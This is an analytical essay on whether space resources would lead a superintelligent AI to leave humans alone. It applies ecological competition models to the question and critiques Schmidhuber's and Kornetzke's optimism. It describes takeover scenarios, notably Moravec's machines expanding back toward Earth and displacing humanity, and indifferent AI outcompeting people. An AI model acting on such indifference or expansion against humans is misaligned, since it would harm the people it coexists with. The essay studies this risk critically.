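# Does abundant space make coexistence between humans and AI stable?

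## What is the claim that AI will leave Earth alone?

Some AI researchers and essayists expect very capable AI to spread into space and mostly leave Earth and its people alone. They argue that machines able to run on sunlight and build with raw rock would find most of what they can use away from Earth, and so would have little reason to fight people over the rest. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and less than a billionth of that reaches Earth.

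The claim is about a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly all tasks, including science, engineering and strategy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term in 2014, according to *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*. The claim matters most for an indifferent AI, one whose goals neither favour nor oppose human survival, because an AI that valued people would have a reason to spare them even in a crowded solar system, and one that wanted to eliminate them could attack them however much room it had.

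The claim that AI will leave Earth alone concerns future systems that obtain energy, materials and factories for themselves. We cannot test it on today's systems, because they run in data centres that companies own, and people decide where to build the next one. Moving AI into orbit is so far also a business plan about where people will put machines. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, expects more AI capacity in orbit than on Earth within five years because he thinks costs there will be lower, as Ma (2026) reported in *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth*.

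### Most of the resources are elsewhere

The claim's best-known advocate is Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist whose laboratories developed long short-term memory, a neural network design that Google and Facebook used heavily for speech recognition and translation in the 2010s. He set out the argument in *Falling Walls*, a 2017 essay in Scientific American. He wrote that space is hostile to humans but friendly to suitably designed robots, and that it offers far more than Earth's "thin film of biosphere". He expects some AIs to stay fascinated with life, at least until they fully understand it, but most to turn to the opportunities in space. Self-replicating factories in the asteroid belt would then transform the solar system and, much later, the galaxy.

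Schmidhuber explained the motive more clearly in a 2024 talk, *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that AIs that set their own goals will become smarter than AIs that only imitate people, and will want to build more and bigger AIs. Building takes matter and energy, almost all of which is in outer space, so he expects them to go there. His timeline is bold and has varied. In 2016 he told an audience to expect trillions of robot factories in the asteroid belt by 2050 and a colonised galaxy a few million years later, according to Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*. A year later, he estimated that colonising the galaxy would take only a few hundred thousand years.

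Schmidhuber's second reassurance does not depend on resources. In an interview, BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he said that beings are mostly interested in others like themselves, so superintelligent AIs will attend mainly to one another. People are smarter than ants but do not set out to kill them, and there are still many ants. This shows that a large gap in ability need not lead to deliberate extermination. It is weaker evidence of safety, because builders destroy ant nests without taking any interest in ants. Ants as a group survive because people have left so much ground unbuilt.

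The resource argument predicts only where most growth will go, but Earth's safety depends on what the rest does. Schmidhuber himself expects an "incredibly diverse variety" of AIs with partly conflicting goals, so a preference shared by most of them would not be shared by all. If an industry ran on the Sun's whole output and spent just one billionth of that energy on Earth, it would still use more than twice the power of all the sunlight that falls on the planet. Space's advantage over Earth is also smaller for matter than for energy. The asteroid belt has less than a thousandth of Earth's mass, and Earth is the largest rocky body in the solar system.

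People usually imagine such an expansion ending in a Dyson swarm, a hypothetical cloud of solar collectors around the Sun that captures most of its light. A swarm inside Earth's orbit would darken the planet unless its builder left a gap. So an AI could transform the solar system and leave Earth alone only if something made Earth an exception.

*Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence* (2026), by the essayist Oliver Kornetzke, makes a more recent version of the claim. Kornetzke assumes the worst case, an autonomous AI whose goals are incompatible with human ones and which regards people as a threat. He argues that even this AI would not necessarily exterminate people, because it could negotiate, deter them, make itself indispensable or leave. Anyone who thinks it could defeat governments, he says, should also accept that it could manufacture and fly in space without human help. He asks why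 it would take on eight billion "territorial primates" when nearly everything else within reach is empty.

The claim is strongest when Schmidhuber's premises are added. Almost all the energy is in space, machines work well there, and taking Earth would mean a dangerous conflict over very little. Any AI that could win the conflict could also avoid it. Even an AI indifferent to humans would therefore expand outwards.

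Kornetzke's demand for consistency is fair, but it also weakens his own premise that the risk of conflict would hold an AI back. The more capable the AI, the less it has to fear from fighting eight billion people. It also wouldn't have to give up Earth to go to the asteroids, because a large industry can operate in both places at once. The argument from danger is most convincing for an AI that can already leave Earth but cannot yet win easily, and it is far from obvious how long that period would last.

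### Moravec's robots leave, and then come back

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, forecast the same outward movement in the early 1990s, but he did not expect it to stay outward.

Moravec's account of why robots leave is largely economic. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) supposed that by the middle of this century, fully automated companies will do the world's work, obey laws that humans have built into their software, and pay the taxes that keep humanity in comfortable retirement. High taxes on large and dangerous facilities push these companies off the planet, while competition for Earth's customers forces them into ever larger research projects. A small "seed" colony on an asteroid can use local material and sunlight to build a plant of almost any size. Some colonies then lose their parent companies. Moravec called these colonies "Exes", and used the same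 name for former humans who have given up their legal standing and their right to live on Earth for the freedom to rebuild themselves. The built-in laws constrain the Exes less and less. He wrote that they can grow for a very long time before they have any significant effect on the galaxy.

Moravec's scenario resembles Schmidhuber's, but his Earth stays quiet because human voters forbid unlimited growth on the planet and law-abiding companies suppress rogue ones, not because space is abundant. He also suggested extending this policing into a planetary defence against activity elsewhere in the solar system. Beyond the reach of that defence, an entity that falls behind its neighbours is likely to be "eaten", meaning that another entity uses its matter and energy. He thought this might routinely happen to people who stay too long on slow-moving Earth before becoming Exes.

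Undeveloped space also runs out. Moravec (1992) wrote in *Pigs in Cyberspace* that as robot organisations grow, an ever smaller share of their territory is undeveloped, and success comes to depend on making better use of the matter and space already within reach. This challenges the argument from abundance, because empty space relieves competition only while some of it is still empty and near enough to be worth reaching.

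Moravec described the ending to Charles Platt in *Superhumanism*, an interview for Wired in October 1995. A company fails and leaves its research division unsupervised in space, where it becomes "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". The machines soon turn all the local material into more machines and use all the available solar energy. They rarely fight one another, because fighting wastes energy and a third party can eat the pieces. In the next passage, which Elon University keeps in a database of predictions, the machines form a sphere of computation inside a shell of robots, "expanding outward toward Earth", and are eventually tempted to use the planet. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," Moravec said. He was cheerful about this and expected the takeover to be swift and painless, and the machines to remember their ancestors with interest. Elsewhere,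 he compared humanity's position with that of South America's marsupials when northern mammals arrived.

Moravec's forecast is a chain of guesses, and several of his dates for earlier generations of robots have passed without the robots he described. It is still useful here as a counterexample, because he accepts every premise about the resources in space and assumes his machines are fairly peaceful, yet predicts that they will reach Earth. Anyone who infers safety from abundance has to explain which step in his reasoning is wrong.

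### Three claims that often pass for one

People who say that AI will leave Earth alone may mean that it will not need Earth, that it will live in a different niche from humans, or that it will spare Earth because it would give up so little by doing so. Writers switch freely between these claims, but the claims depend on different facts, so support for one is not support for the others.

The first argument is that an AI would not need Earth. *AI and Planet Earth are incompatible*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AI would be launching rockets from the Moon before it started building on Earth, because the Moon has no water, weather or inhabitants and its low gravity makes mining and construction much cheaper. For an AI not to need Earth, it must be able to make and repair everything it uses, including computer chips, from materials found elsewhere. Even then, people would be protected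 only if the AI also declined to use things it did not need. An indifferent AI has no general reason to decline, and would use Earth whenever the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

The answer also depends on the AI's limiting resource, meaning the one whose shortage currently holds back its growth. A wheat field short of phosphorus does not yield more under a brighter sun. Similarly, sunlight beyond Earth helps an AI grow only once sunlight is its limiting resource. A young AI industry might instead be short of chip factories, rockets or electrical power on Earth. AI could therefore need Earth while it builds an industry in space, even if it no longer does once that industry is mature.

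The niche version makes a stronger claim. An organism's niche is the set of conditions it tolerates and resources it uses, along with its effects on them. For humans and AI to live in different niches, they must depend on different limiting resources, or on the same ones in different places, and neither side's waste heat, shade or pollution can seriously harm the other. Ugo Bardi makes a similar argument in *The Limits to AIs*, saying that chimpanzees have managed to survive because they never competed directly with people. The physicist Frank Tipler gives the usual evidence in *AI's Will Save Us All* (2015), which is that AIs are adapted to living off Earth and no carbon-based animal is.

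That evidence shows less than it seems to. Machines that can work in a vacuum can operate in more places than humans can, but those places may still include everywhere humans live. For example, robots that can run on an asteroid can also run in Kansas. According to *Why Humanity's Slow Space Progress Lags AI*, AI threatens a biological species less severely once the two no longer share the same limited space. But the paper's remedy is for the biological species to settle several planets, rather than trust AI to move out.

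One version of the claim accepts that Earth might be useful to an AI but holds that preserving humans would take a tiny share of its resources. A human body runs on around 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a calculation that appears in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*. That is about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. The core of Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply is that a small resource requirement is a reason to preserve something only for an agent that wants it preserved. This version therefore needs an AI that gives at least a little weight to human survival or to something that depends on it. An indifferent AI by definition gives it none, so the argument cannot apply to that AI unless keeping people alive brings some further benefit.

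An AI might leave Earth alone because it cares slightly about the life there. Nate Soares calls this a common intuition in *But why would the AI kill us?* and replies that making an AI care even a tiny bit, and keep caring as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as solving the entire alignment problem, which means giving an AI the goals its makers intend. Kornetzke argues that an AI that valued knowledge would not destroy the biosphere, because it holds the only copy of some four billion years of evolutionary information. But an AI could record genomes and ecosystems without keeping them alive. Its interest might also be temporary, since Schmidhuber expects some AIs to be fascinated with life only until they understand it.

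### Calm, stability and ecology

In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (1997), the programmer Hal Finney used "stability" in the ordinary sense of calm. He read Moravec as predicting "temporary stability", in which the AIs in space would leave Earth alone for some time while their skills matured. He contrasted this with the AI researcher Hugo de Garis's forecast that people who want to build superintelligence will flee into space and their opponents will pursue them with weapons.

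Ecologists call coexistence stable when both populations persist and either one can recover after being reduced to small numbers. This is the sense that matters here, and it requires more than peace. Suppose a war or an epidemic killed 99% of people. If coexistence with AI were stable, the survivors would multiply again even with a full-sized AI industry around them. If machines took over the vacated land and water, and the human population stayed low or kept falling, coexistence had not been stable. Decades without an attack would not show whether humans could recover from such a loss.

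Ecology could help here because it studies competition without assuming hostility. A tall tree can shade out a seedling without any hostility, and an indifferent AI would compete with people in the same way. Ecologists can often predict whether the smaller plant will survive from what each plant uses and how much it leaves for the other. Moravec and Schmidhuber already use ecological terms such as "wildlife", "niches" and "AI ecologies", though neither works out what ecological theory implies for people.

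The comparison with trees is imperfect because a superintelligence, unlike a tree, might foresee a shortage, sign a treaty or redesign itself to run on something else. It is also unclear whether to measure the AI population in machines, running programs or watts of power. But we can still compare how much each side's growth limits its own future growth with how much it limits the other's.

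## When can two competitors live together?

The biologist Georgy Gause, working in Moscow, made some of the earliest measurements of how strongly competitors limit themselves and each other. *The Struggle for Existence* (1934) describes how he grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism, in glass tubes on the same bacteria. Each tube held five cubic centimetres of salt water and a fixed dose of bacteria, which could not multiply there. Every day Gause spun the tube in a centrifuge so that the cells sank, then replaced the old liquid with fresh food. He also removed a tenth of the cells each day to count them.

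When Gause grew each species alone, it multiplied until it had used up the food supply and then held steady. In the cleaner of his two set-ups, *P. aurelia* levelled off at 105 units of volume and *P. caudatum* at 64. These levels are their carrying capacities, the population sizes that the resources can sustain without a competitor. Doubling the bacteria they fed on roughly doubled both levels, so food limited both populations. When Gause put the two species together, they had taken up all the food by the fifth day, with about 65 units of *P. aurelia* and 25 of *P. caudatum*. After that, *P. aurelia* kept increasing and *P. caudatum* declined until it died out.

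Neither species attacked the other, and the cells filled well under a thousandth of the water. *P. caudatum* still died out, because it was short of something other than space.

In Gause's experiments, two yeast species stopped growing while a good deal of sugar remained in the tube, because the alcohol they produced was killing their young buds. One species, *Schizosaccharomyces*, made about twice as much alcohol for its volume as the other, *Saccharomyces*. A unit of *Schizosaccharomyces* held back *Saccharomyces* about three times as much as another unit of *Saccharomyces* did. With more air in the tube, this ratio fell to 1.25. So competitors can harm each other through their waste as well as through what they eat, and a large stock of unused food doesn't prevent this.

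The winner also depended on the conditions. *P. caudatum* lost partly because the bacteria in the tubes gave off waste that slowed its growth. Gause and two colleagues found that without that species of bacteria, *P. caudatum* multiplied faster than *P. aurelia*, though *P. aurelia* still tolerated *Paramecium* waste better.

In 1935, however, Gause reported that *P. caudatum* could live alongside a third species, *P. bursaria*, a result that *Ingredients for protist coexistence* takes as its starting point. *P. bursaria* carries green algae inside its cell, and later experiments suggest that these algae allow the two species to coexist.

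### Hardin's four words

The best-known wording of the idea behind these experiments is "Complete competitors cannot coexist", from the biologist Garrett Hardin's *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (1960). Hardin wrote that all four words were ambiguous and that he had chosen them for that reason, since nobody yet knew the exact limits of the principle.

In Hardin's longer version, if two populations that do not interbreed occupy exactly the same niche in the same territory, and one multiplies even slightly faster, it will eventually displace the other completely. He thought one would always multiply faster in practice, because no two things in the real world are precisely equal.

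He illustrated this with an imaginary bank with two depositors. It pays one 2% compound interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes one million from them in proportion to their balances. The depositor with the higher rate eventually has all the money, but if they start with equal balances, it would take nearly 190,000 years for the other to get down to a last cent.

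The mathematician Claude Lobry is not convinced by the bank example. In *Évolution du principe d'exclusion compétitive*, a history of the principle, Lobry (2025) asks where the competition is, since each cut takes the same proportion from both depositors. The outcome depends entirely on the cap on their combined savings. A dollar in either account brings the next cut equally close, which amounts to assuming that the depositors limit each other exactly as much as they limit themselves. If the bank had capped each account separately, both depositors would have stayed rich.

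A more serious problem is that facts alone cannot show the principle to be wrong, as Hardin conceded. If two similar species go on living together, a believer concludes that they must differ in some way nobody has noticed yet. Hardin defended this by comparing the principle to Newton's first law, which physicists also cannot test in isolation, because no object is ever free of outside forces. A reply in Science that August, *Competitive Exclusion* (1960), found little justification for the principle as usually formulated and warned that a trite maxim could lead people to neglect important evidence. Simha (2022) similarly complains that the principle obliges ecologists to find a difference to explain every case of coexistence.

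Some cases are hard to reconcile with competitive exclusion. *Individual-based model for coevolving competing populations* (Charret, Louzada and Costa, 2018) describes two species of *Dichotomius* beetle that use the same resources in the same way and have turned up in equal numbers in every experiment so far. The paper's model could not explain why both persist.

Hardin's wording settles very little about people and AI. They are not complete competitors, since people live on food and machines run on electricity. Whether they can coexist depends on how different two competitors have to be, which is a quantitative question.

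### The competition equations

The standard equations carry the names of Alfred Lotka, an American chemist by training, and Vito Volterra, an Italian mathematician. Volterra's version from the 1920s assumed that both species drew on one food supply in the same way, and one species always disappeared. Lotka dropped that restriction in 1932 and found, as Lobry recounts, that both could sometimes survive. Gause then wrote the equations in the form that ecologists still use:

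dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × [1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂)/K₁]

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × [1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁)/K₂]

The symbols have these meanings:

- N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations, and dN₁/dt and dN₂/dt are the rates at which those sizes change over time.
- r₁ and r₂ are the growth rates per member when a population is small and has no competitor.
- K₁ and K₂ are the carrying capacities.
- α₁₂ is a competition coefficient. It measures how much one unit of population 2 reduces the growth of population 1, relative to one more unit of population 1 itself. α₂₁ measures the effect in the other direction.

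The bracket is the share of the room for growth that is still unused. If population 1 is alone and tiny, the bracket is close to 1 and the population grows at nearly its full rate. When it reaches N₁ = K₁, the bracket is zero and growth stops. Each unit of population 2 uses up as much of the room for growth as α₁₂ units of population 1 would. Population 1 can stand for people and population 2 for an AI industry.

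Treating the coefficients as constant is a simplification. In the first days of Gause's mixed cultures, *P. caudatum* grew slightly better with its competitor than without it, and the coefficients changed as the food ran down. A superintelligence that redesigned its own industry would change them too. The equations' predictions hold only while the coefficients stay the same.

### Recovering from rarity

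To test whether population 1 can recover from rarity, as stable coexistence requires, suppose it has almost vanished and population 2 has grown to its full size without it. Then N₁ is close to 0 and N₂ equals K₂, so the growth rate per member of population 1 is

r₁ × [1 − α₁₂K₂/K₁].

This is positive when α₁₂K₂ is smaller than K₁, or in other words when

α₁₂ < K₁/K₂.

The product α₁₂K₂ is the room that a full-sized population 2 takes away from population 1. Population 1 recovers if something is left over, and anything that raises K₂ alone makes that harder. The same steps with the labels swapped show that population 2 recovers from rarity when

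α₂₁ < K₂/K₁.

These conditions also predict the same survivors whatever unit we use to measure the AI population, provided that everyone uses the same one. If we count half-machines instead of machines, K₂ doubles, but each unit does half as much harm, so α₁₂ halves and α₁₂K₂ stays the same.

Each condition can hold or fail, which gives four outcomes. The examples in the table use a carrying capacity of 100 for both populations, so the two can coexist only if both coefficients are below 1.

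| Can population 1 recover? | Can population 2 recover? | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both persist | α₁₂ = 0.5, α₂₁ = 0.5 |
| Yes | No | Population 1 eliminates population 2 | α₁₂ = 0.5, α₂₁ = 1.2 |
| No | Yes | Population 2 eliminates population 1 | α₁₂ = 1.2, α₂₁ = 0.5 |
| No | No | Whichever is established first keeps the other out | α₁₂ = 1.5, α₂₁ = 1.5 |

When both coefficients are 0.5, the populations stop changing once N₁ + 0.5N₂ = 100 and N₂ + 0.5N₁ = 100, which happens at about 67 each. Each population is smaller than it would be alone, but their total of about 133 is larger than either could reach by itself. If a disaster leaves population 1 with a single member, population 2 expands to nearly 100 and takes up about 50 of population 1's 100 places. Population 1 still has about half its room free, so it multiplies at about half its maximum rate, and both populations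 return to about 67.

Raising both coefficients to 1.5 reverses this. A population of 100 now takes up 150 of its competitor's places, more than the competitor has, so whichever population is rare shrinks. There is still a balance point at 40 each, but it is unstable. If both grow at the same rate and one starts at 41 and the other at 40, the larger one takes over.

The flour beetle experiments of the ecologist Thomas Park may be a real example of this. Park kept two species of *Tribolium* together in closed containers for more than a decade. Hardin reports that one species always eliminated the other, but that under some fixed conditions the survivor varied. Hardin thought it unclear how to interpret this. Small differences at the start, or luck while the populations were small, could have decided which species survived.

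People are already established on Earth and large AI industries are not. In this case, that head start protects people only if they can stop an AI industry from growing while it is small. They could do so today, but they are building the industry.

### Where growth rates matter

The growth rates r₁ and r₂ appear in neither condition, so a population that multiplies a hundred times faster than its competitor reaches the outcome sooner but does not win because of its speed. Growth rates can affect who wins in the case where the first arrival wins, because a fast grower that starts behind can overtake its competitor before either is established.

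This result depends on holding the carrying capacities fixed. Charret and colleagues write the same model without separate symbols for them, so a population's carrying capacity is its growth rate divided by the strength of its competition with itself. In that form, faster growth does change who wins, because it raises the carrying capacity. The two forms are algebraically equivalent, and which one to use depends on what limits the population. If a fixed supply of food determines the carrying capacity, breeding faster does not raise it.

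Steady losses also make growth rates matter again, as Gause's *Paramecium* experiment shows. Gause calculated from the carrying capacities that a unit of *P. caudatum* ate 1.64 times as much as a unit of *P. aurelia*, and used that figure as the competition coefficient. The ratio of the carrying capacities, 105/64, is also 1.64, so the coefficient sits exactly on the boundary where, on food alone, the equations favour neither species.

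The daily counting broke the tie because it removed part of each population. If a population loses a fraction m per day, it levels off at K × (1 − m/r) instead of at K, which hurts slow growers more. The growth rate r was 1.12 per day for *P. aurelia* and 0.79 for *P. caudatum*. With a loss of 0.1 per day, their effective carrying capacities fall to about 96 and 56, and the ratio between them rises from 1.64 to 1.71. At that ratio, *P. aurelia* can recover from rarity but *P. caudatum* cannot. Gause likewise explained that after each removal the faster-growing species regained its own loss and took some of the other's food as well.

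The same would apply if a long war or a run of accidents caused steady losses that fell equally on people and on an AI industry. If factories can replace machines faster than families can replace people, those losses favour the machines even when neither side targets the other.

### How much difference is enough

Hernández-García, López and colleagues (2009) show in *Species competition* that the competition coefficients determine whether a mixture is stable, provided that a mixture with positive numbers of every species exists. Whether one exists also depends on the carrying capacities. Ecologists often summarize the theory by saying that two species coexist when each limits itself more than it limits the other, which is useful but can mislead. With coefficients of 1.2 and 0.5, for example, competition within the two populations is stronger on average than competition between them, but population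 1 still dies out.

The ecologist Peter Chesson separated the two requirements. His framework, modern coexistence theory, uses the same test of recovery from rarity, which Stevenson (2022), in *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem*, sets out in Chesson's notation. It then splits the result into two numbers. Niche overlap, written ρ, measures how far the competitors limit each other as strongly as they limit themselves. In the equations above it is

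ρ = √(α₁₂α₂₁).

The fitness ratio measures how well population 1 does against population 2 on average, once overlap is set aside:

fitness ratio = (K₁/K₂) × √(α₂₁/α₁₂).

Both populations recover from rarity exactly when

ρ < fitness ratio < 1/ρ.

The left inequality is the condition for population 1, and the right one is the condition for population 2. Substituting the two definitions and cancelling the square roots gives back α₁₂ < K₁/K₂ and α₂₁ < K₂/K₁. If ρ is above 1, no fitness ratio can satisfy both inequalities, so either the same competitor wins regardless of which arrives first, or whichever arrives first wins.

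In the baseline example the overlap ρ is 0.5 and the fitness ratio is 1, within the limits of 0.5 and 2. Either population could become almost twice as fit as the other without eliminating it. At an overlap of 0.9, an advantage of about 11% is enough to eliminate the other population. Hardin's principle is the special case in which the overlap is complete and any advantage is enough. Gause's *P. aurelia* and *P. caudatum* overlapped completely, so the advantage of about 4% that the daily removal gave *P. aurelia* was enough to eliminate *P. caudatum*.

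Under Chesson's condition, the niche overlap that a weaker competitor can survive shrinks as the stronger one's advantage grows. A superintelligence might have a very large average advantage over people in any contest for resources. If that advantage were a thousandfold, overlap would have to be below one part in a thousand for people to recover from a disaster. The argument from separate niches therefore needs to show more than that people and AI mostly use different things.

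### The lowest level of a shared resource

The coefficients in these equations measure how much harm competitors do, but not how they do it. The ecologist David Tilman proposed a mechanism based on R* ("R star"), the resource level at which a population's growth balances its losses. The population grows when the resource is above R* and shrinks when it is below.

When two microbes live on one nutrient that flows in steadily, both multiply while it is plentiful and draw its level down. Once the level falls to the higher of their two R* values, the microbe with that value stops growing. The other can still grow, so it pushes the level lower and the first microbe starves. The competitor that can persist on the lowest level of a shared limiting resource wins.

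For many microbes, a simple formula gives this level:

R* = h × m/(g − m).

Here g is the maximum growth rate, m is the loss rate, and h is the nutrient level at which the microbe grows at half its maximum rate. Suppose both microbes lose 0.5 of their population per day. Microbe A has h = 4 and g = 2.5, so its R* is 1. Microbe B has h = 2 and g = 1, so its R* is 2. B gets closer to its maximum growth rate when the nutrient is scarce, but A wins because its maximum is much higher.

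Lobry describes how Stephen Hubbell and a colleague tested this rule in 1980. They used an index that amounts to the same quantity to predict the winner between laboratory bacteria, starting with *E. coli* against *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, and the experiments agreed with the predictions. The theory also implied that the outcome doesn't depend on how efficiently a species turns the nutrient into new cells.

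Needing only a tiny share of the solar system's energy may not protect people, because a competitor that needs little of a resource in total may still be unable to live on a low level of it. Wheat needs fairly bright light however few people eat it. If machines could keep expanding on sunlight too dim for crops, then on this theory they could go on taking it after farming had failed.

A second limiting resource can allow a second species to persist. A population holds steady when its growth equals its losses, and with one limiting resource this happens at a single resource level, R*. Two species with different R* values can't both hold steady on the same resource, because it would have to be at two levels at once. With two resources, there can be a combination of levels at which both species hold steady, for example when one alga is limited by phosphorus and another by silicon. This combination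 is stable if each species uses relatively more of the resource that limits itself, because each then limits its own growth more than the other's. If each uses relatively more of the resource that limits the other, whichever species establishes first excludes the other. In general, no more species can persist at constant numbers than there are limiting resources.

The algae inside *P. bursaria* seem to provide such a second resource. They use light to make carbohydrates, which their host can use along with the bacteria it catches. *Ingredients for protist coexistence* reports an experiment that removed the algae from some of the hosts. *P. bursaria* coexisted with a competitor that ate the same bacteria when it had its algae, but one species excluded the other when the algae were removed. The experimenters repeated this with two different competitors, and the results matched the R* values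 measured for each species grown alone. Chemicals from the *P. bursaria* cultures also seemed to affect one of the competitors, as Gause had suspected in his tubes, so food may not fully explain the results.

In that experiment, a food source inside one competitor's own body protected coexistence. Sunlight far from Earth is a different kind of second resource. It adds to what an AI industry can use but feeds nobody on Earth, and it helps people only if it changes what limits the AI here.

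### The paradox of the plankton

According to Lobry, a mountain lake can hold hundreds of species of drifting algae that share only about ten resources. This conflicts with the rule that the number of species cannot exceed the number of limiting resources, which would allow very few kinds of algae in a lake. The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson drew attention to the puzzle in 1961 as the "paradox of the plankton". The water is fairly well mixed, so the species have few separate places to live, and in summer nutrients are scarce enough for competition to be severe.

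Hutchinson's main answer was that the lake never reaches equilibrium. Exclusion takes time, and if the seasons change on a similar timescale, conditions may stop favoring the leading species before it has eliminated the others. Experiments support part of this. In the 1980s the ecologist Ulrich Sommer added phosphate to algal cultures in pulses instead of a steady stream, and found that the fluctuations helped maintain diversity.

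The competitors can create the fluctuations themselves. Around 1980 Robert Armstrong and Richard McGehee proved that two consumers can persist on a single living resource if all three populations keep rising and falling. Other mechanisms can prevent exclusion, including a trade-off between competing well and colonising empty places quickly.

Hutchinson still found the theory useful for working out where to look for what was keeping the losing species alive. But the paradox makes it risky to infer much from coexistence that has lasted for some time. Two populations may be living together because their niches differ enough, because changing conditions keep interrupting the competition, or because the weaker one is dying out slowly.

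A changing environment does not reliably let both competitors survive either. Stevenson simulated two kinds of foragers on a grid of 2,500 cells, identical except in how readily they bred. In constant conditions, ten fast breeders introduced among a hundred slow ones always drove the slow ones extinct. This took about 650 generations on average, or about 1,200 when the fast breeders' advantage was smaller. Adding winters sometimes let both survive, because the slow breeders entered winter with larger food reserves and the fast ones recovered quickly from low numbers in spring. But this worked only in narrow ranges of season length and breeding rate, and runs with identical settings could end within a single season or last more than a million generations. Even then, the coexistence did not meet the strict definition of stability, because the fast breeders could not survive their first winter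 if they entered it in large numbers.

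## Does extra room for one competitor protect the other?

In the baseline example, two populations with carrying capacities of 100 and competition coefficients of 0.5 settle at about 67 each. Suppose population 2 then gains a resource that population 1 cannot use. Its carrying capacity K₂ rises and nothing else changes. The two Lotka–Volterra equations now balance at

N₁ = (K₁ − α₁₂K₂)/(1 − α₁₂α₂₁)

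N₂ = (K₂ − α₂₁K₁)/(1 − α₁₂α₂₁)

provided that neither number is negative. If N₁ comes out negative, population 1 dies out and population 2 settles at K₂.

| K₂ | Population 1 settles at | Population 2 settles at | Growth rate of population 1 when rare | Fitness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67 | 67 | +50% of r₁ | 1 |
| 150 | 33 | 133 | +25% of r₁ | 0.67 |
| 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 250 | 0 | 250 | −25% of r₁ | 0.4 |

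When K₂ rises to 150, population 1 loses half its members, although its own carrying capacity is still 100. The new members of population 2 live on the new resource, but each still takes up half a place that population 1 could have used. If K₂ exceeds 200, population 1 cannot recover when it is rare, and it dies out.

The niche overlap ρ stays at 0.5 throughout, but raising K₂ to 250 lowers the fitness ratio to 0.4, below the 0.5 minimum for coexistence. So a competitor that gains extra room can eliminate the other even though their niches overlap no more than before.

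The harm occurs because only one competitor gains room. If both carrying capacities rose to 250, the fitness ratio would return to 1 and both populations would settle at about 167. People who picture space as room for everyone assume this kind of shared gain, but the claim that AI will leave Earth alone assumes that machines can use space far more easily than people can.

Population 2 eliminates population 1 once K₂ exceeds K₁/α₁₂, so a smaller α₁₂ raises the limit but doesn't remove it. If K₁ is 100, the limit is 1,000 when α₁₂ is 0.1 and 100,000 when α₁₂ is 0.001. If every unit of an AI industry competed with people, the sunlight available in space could let it grow past even a very high limit.

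### When the extra room is far away

That last condition makes the example unfair to the argument from abundance. A machine on an asteroid takes no land or water from a farmer in Punjab. If nearly all of an AI industry's growth happened in space, most of its machines would never come near the people they supposedly compete with.

The coefficient α₁₂ is an average over all of population 2, so it falls as more of that population lives elsewhere. Suppose population 2 grows to 10,000, but only 100 of its members live alongside population 1 and take up half a place each. The average coefficient is then 0.005, and the whole population takes up 50 places, the same number as a population of 100 did in the baseline example. The objection is right that the total size of the AI population does not matter in itself. The effect on humans depends on how much of that population is on Earth, and on whether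 room elsewhere reduces that amount.

A model with two regions can separate extra room for one competitor from protection for the other. The model is only an illustration, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, but it simplifies a kind that ecologists have used for decades. Simon Levin analysed competition between linked patches of habitat in 1974, and Priyanga Amarasekare reviewed the field in 2003. Ryabov and Blasius count both works among those that extended competition theory from uniform surroundings to space.

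All people live on Earth, along with a number A_E of AI units. K_H and K_E are the carrying capacities of Earth for people and for AI, and K_S is the carrying capacity of space for AI. The competition coefficient of AI units on Earth against people is α. By the same test as before, people can recover from rarity only if

αA_E < K_H.

Here A_E is the size the AI population on Earth reaches when people are rare. If nothing moves between the regions, A_E equals K_E and the test becomes αK_E < K_H, which does not include K_S, the capacity of space. With K_H = 100, K_E = 200 and α = 0.75, the AI population takes up 150 places when people have only 100, so people do not recover, whether space has room for 200 AI units or 200 trillion.

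Room in space can help people only if it draws machines away from Earth. Suppose that a fraction m of the AI units on Earth leaves each year and never returns. The population left behind settles at

A_E = K_E × (1 − m/r),

where r is the growth rate of AI on Earth when it has plenty of room. The same formula described the *Paramecium* that Gause removed from his tubes each day. People now recover if 0.75 × 200 × (1 − m/r) is below 100, which means that m must be more than a third of r.

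If the AI industry on Earth could grow by 30% a year, more than 10% of it would have to leave every year, for as long as people needed the room. One departure would not be enough, because the machines that stayed would multiply and fill the space the others had left. Faster growth would make this harder, because the remaining machines would fill the space sooner.

For emigration to free up room on Earth, hardware also has to leave. An AI could send copies of its software to the asteroid belt by radio, but the data centre it left behind would still take up land and draw power unless someone shut it down. Someone might do so if running machines on Earth became a poor use of parts, but better sites elsewhere don't guarantee that.

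Ecologists have studied more general versions with many patches and uneven movement between them. *Global dynamics of a Lotka-Volterra competition patch model* (2021) proves that, when competition is weak and the routes between patches meet certain conditions, either one species dies out everywhere or the two settle into coexistence, depending on the strength of competition and the rates of movement. Adding a patch therefore does not guarantee that both species survive, even when competition is weak.

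### When the surplus comes back

Machines could also move in the other direction. Ecologists call a place a source if its population produces a surplus, and a sink if its population would shrink without newcomers. Spillover happens when a population moves from a place where it thrives into another and puts more pressure on it than local resources alone would allow.

Suppose Earth can sustain only 100 AI units. With α still at 0.75, they take up 75 of the 100 places, so people start out able to recover. People can no longer recover once there are more than 133 AI units on Earth. If AI grows by 10% a year when uncrowded, a population of 133 would shrink by about 4.4 units a year because Earth can't sustain that many. An inflow from space of more than about 4.4 units a year would therefore keep the AI population above the level at which people can recover.

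If 1,000 AI units live in space, about one in 225 has to come to Earth each year to have this effect. If a million live there, one in 225,000 is enough. Abundance makes things worse here because a larger population in space can overwhelm Earth with a smaller share of its units.

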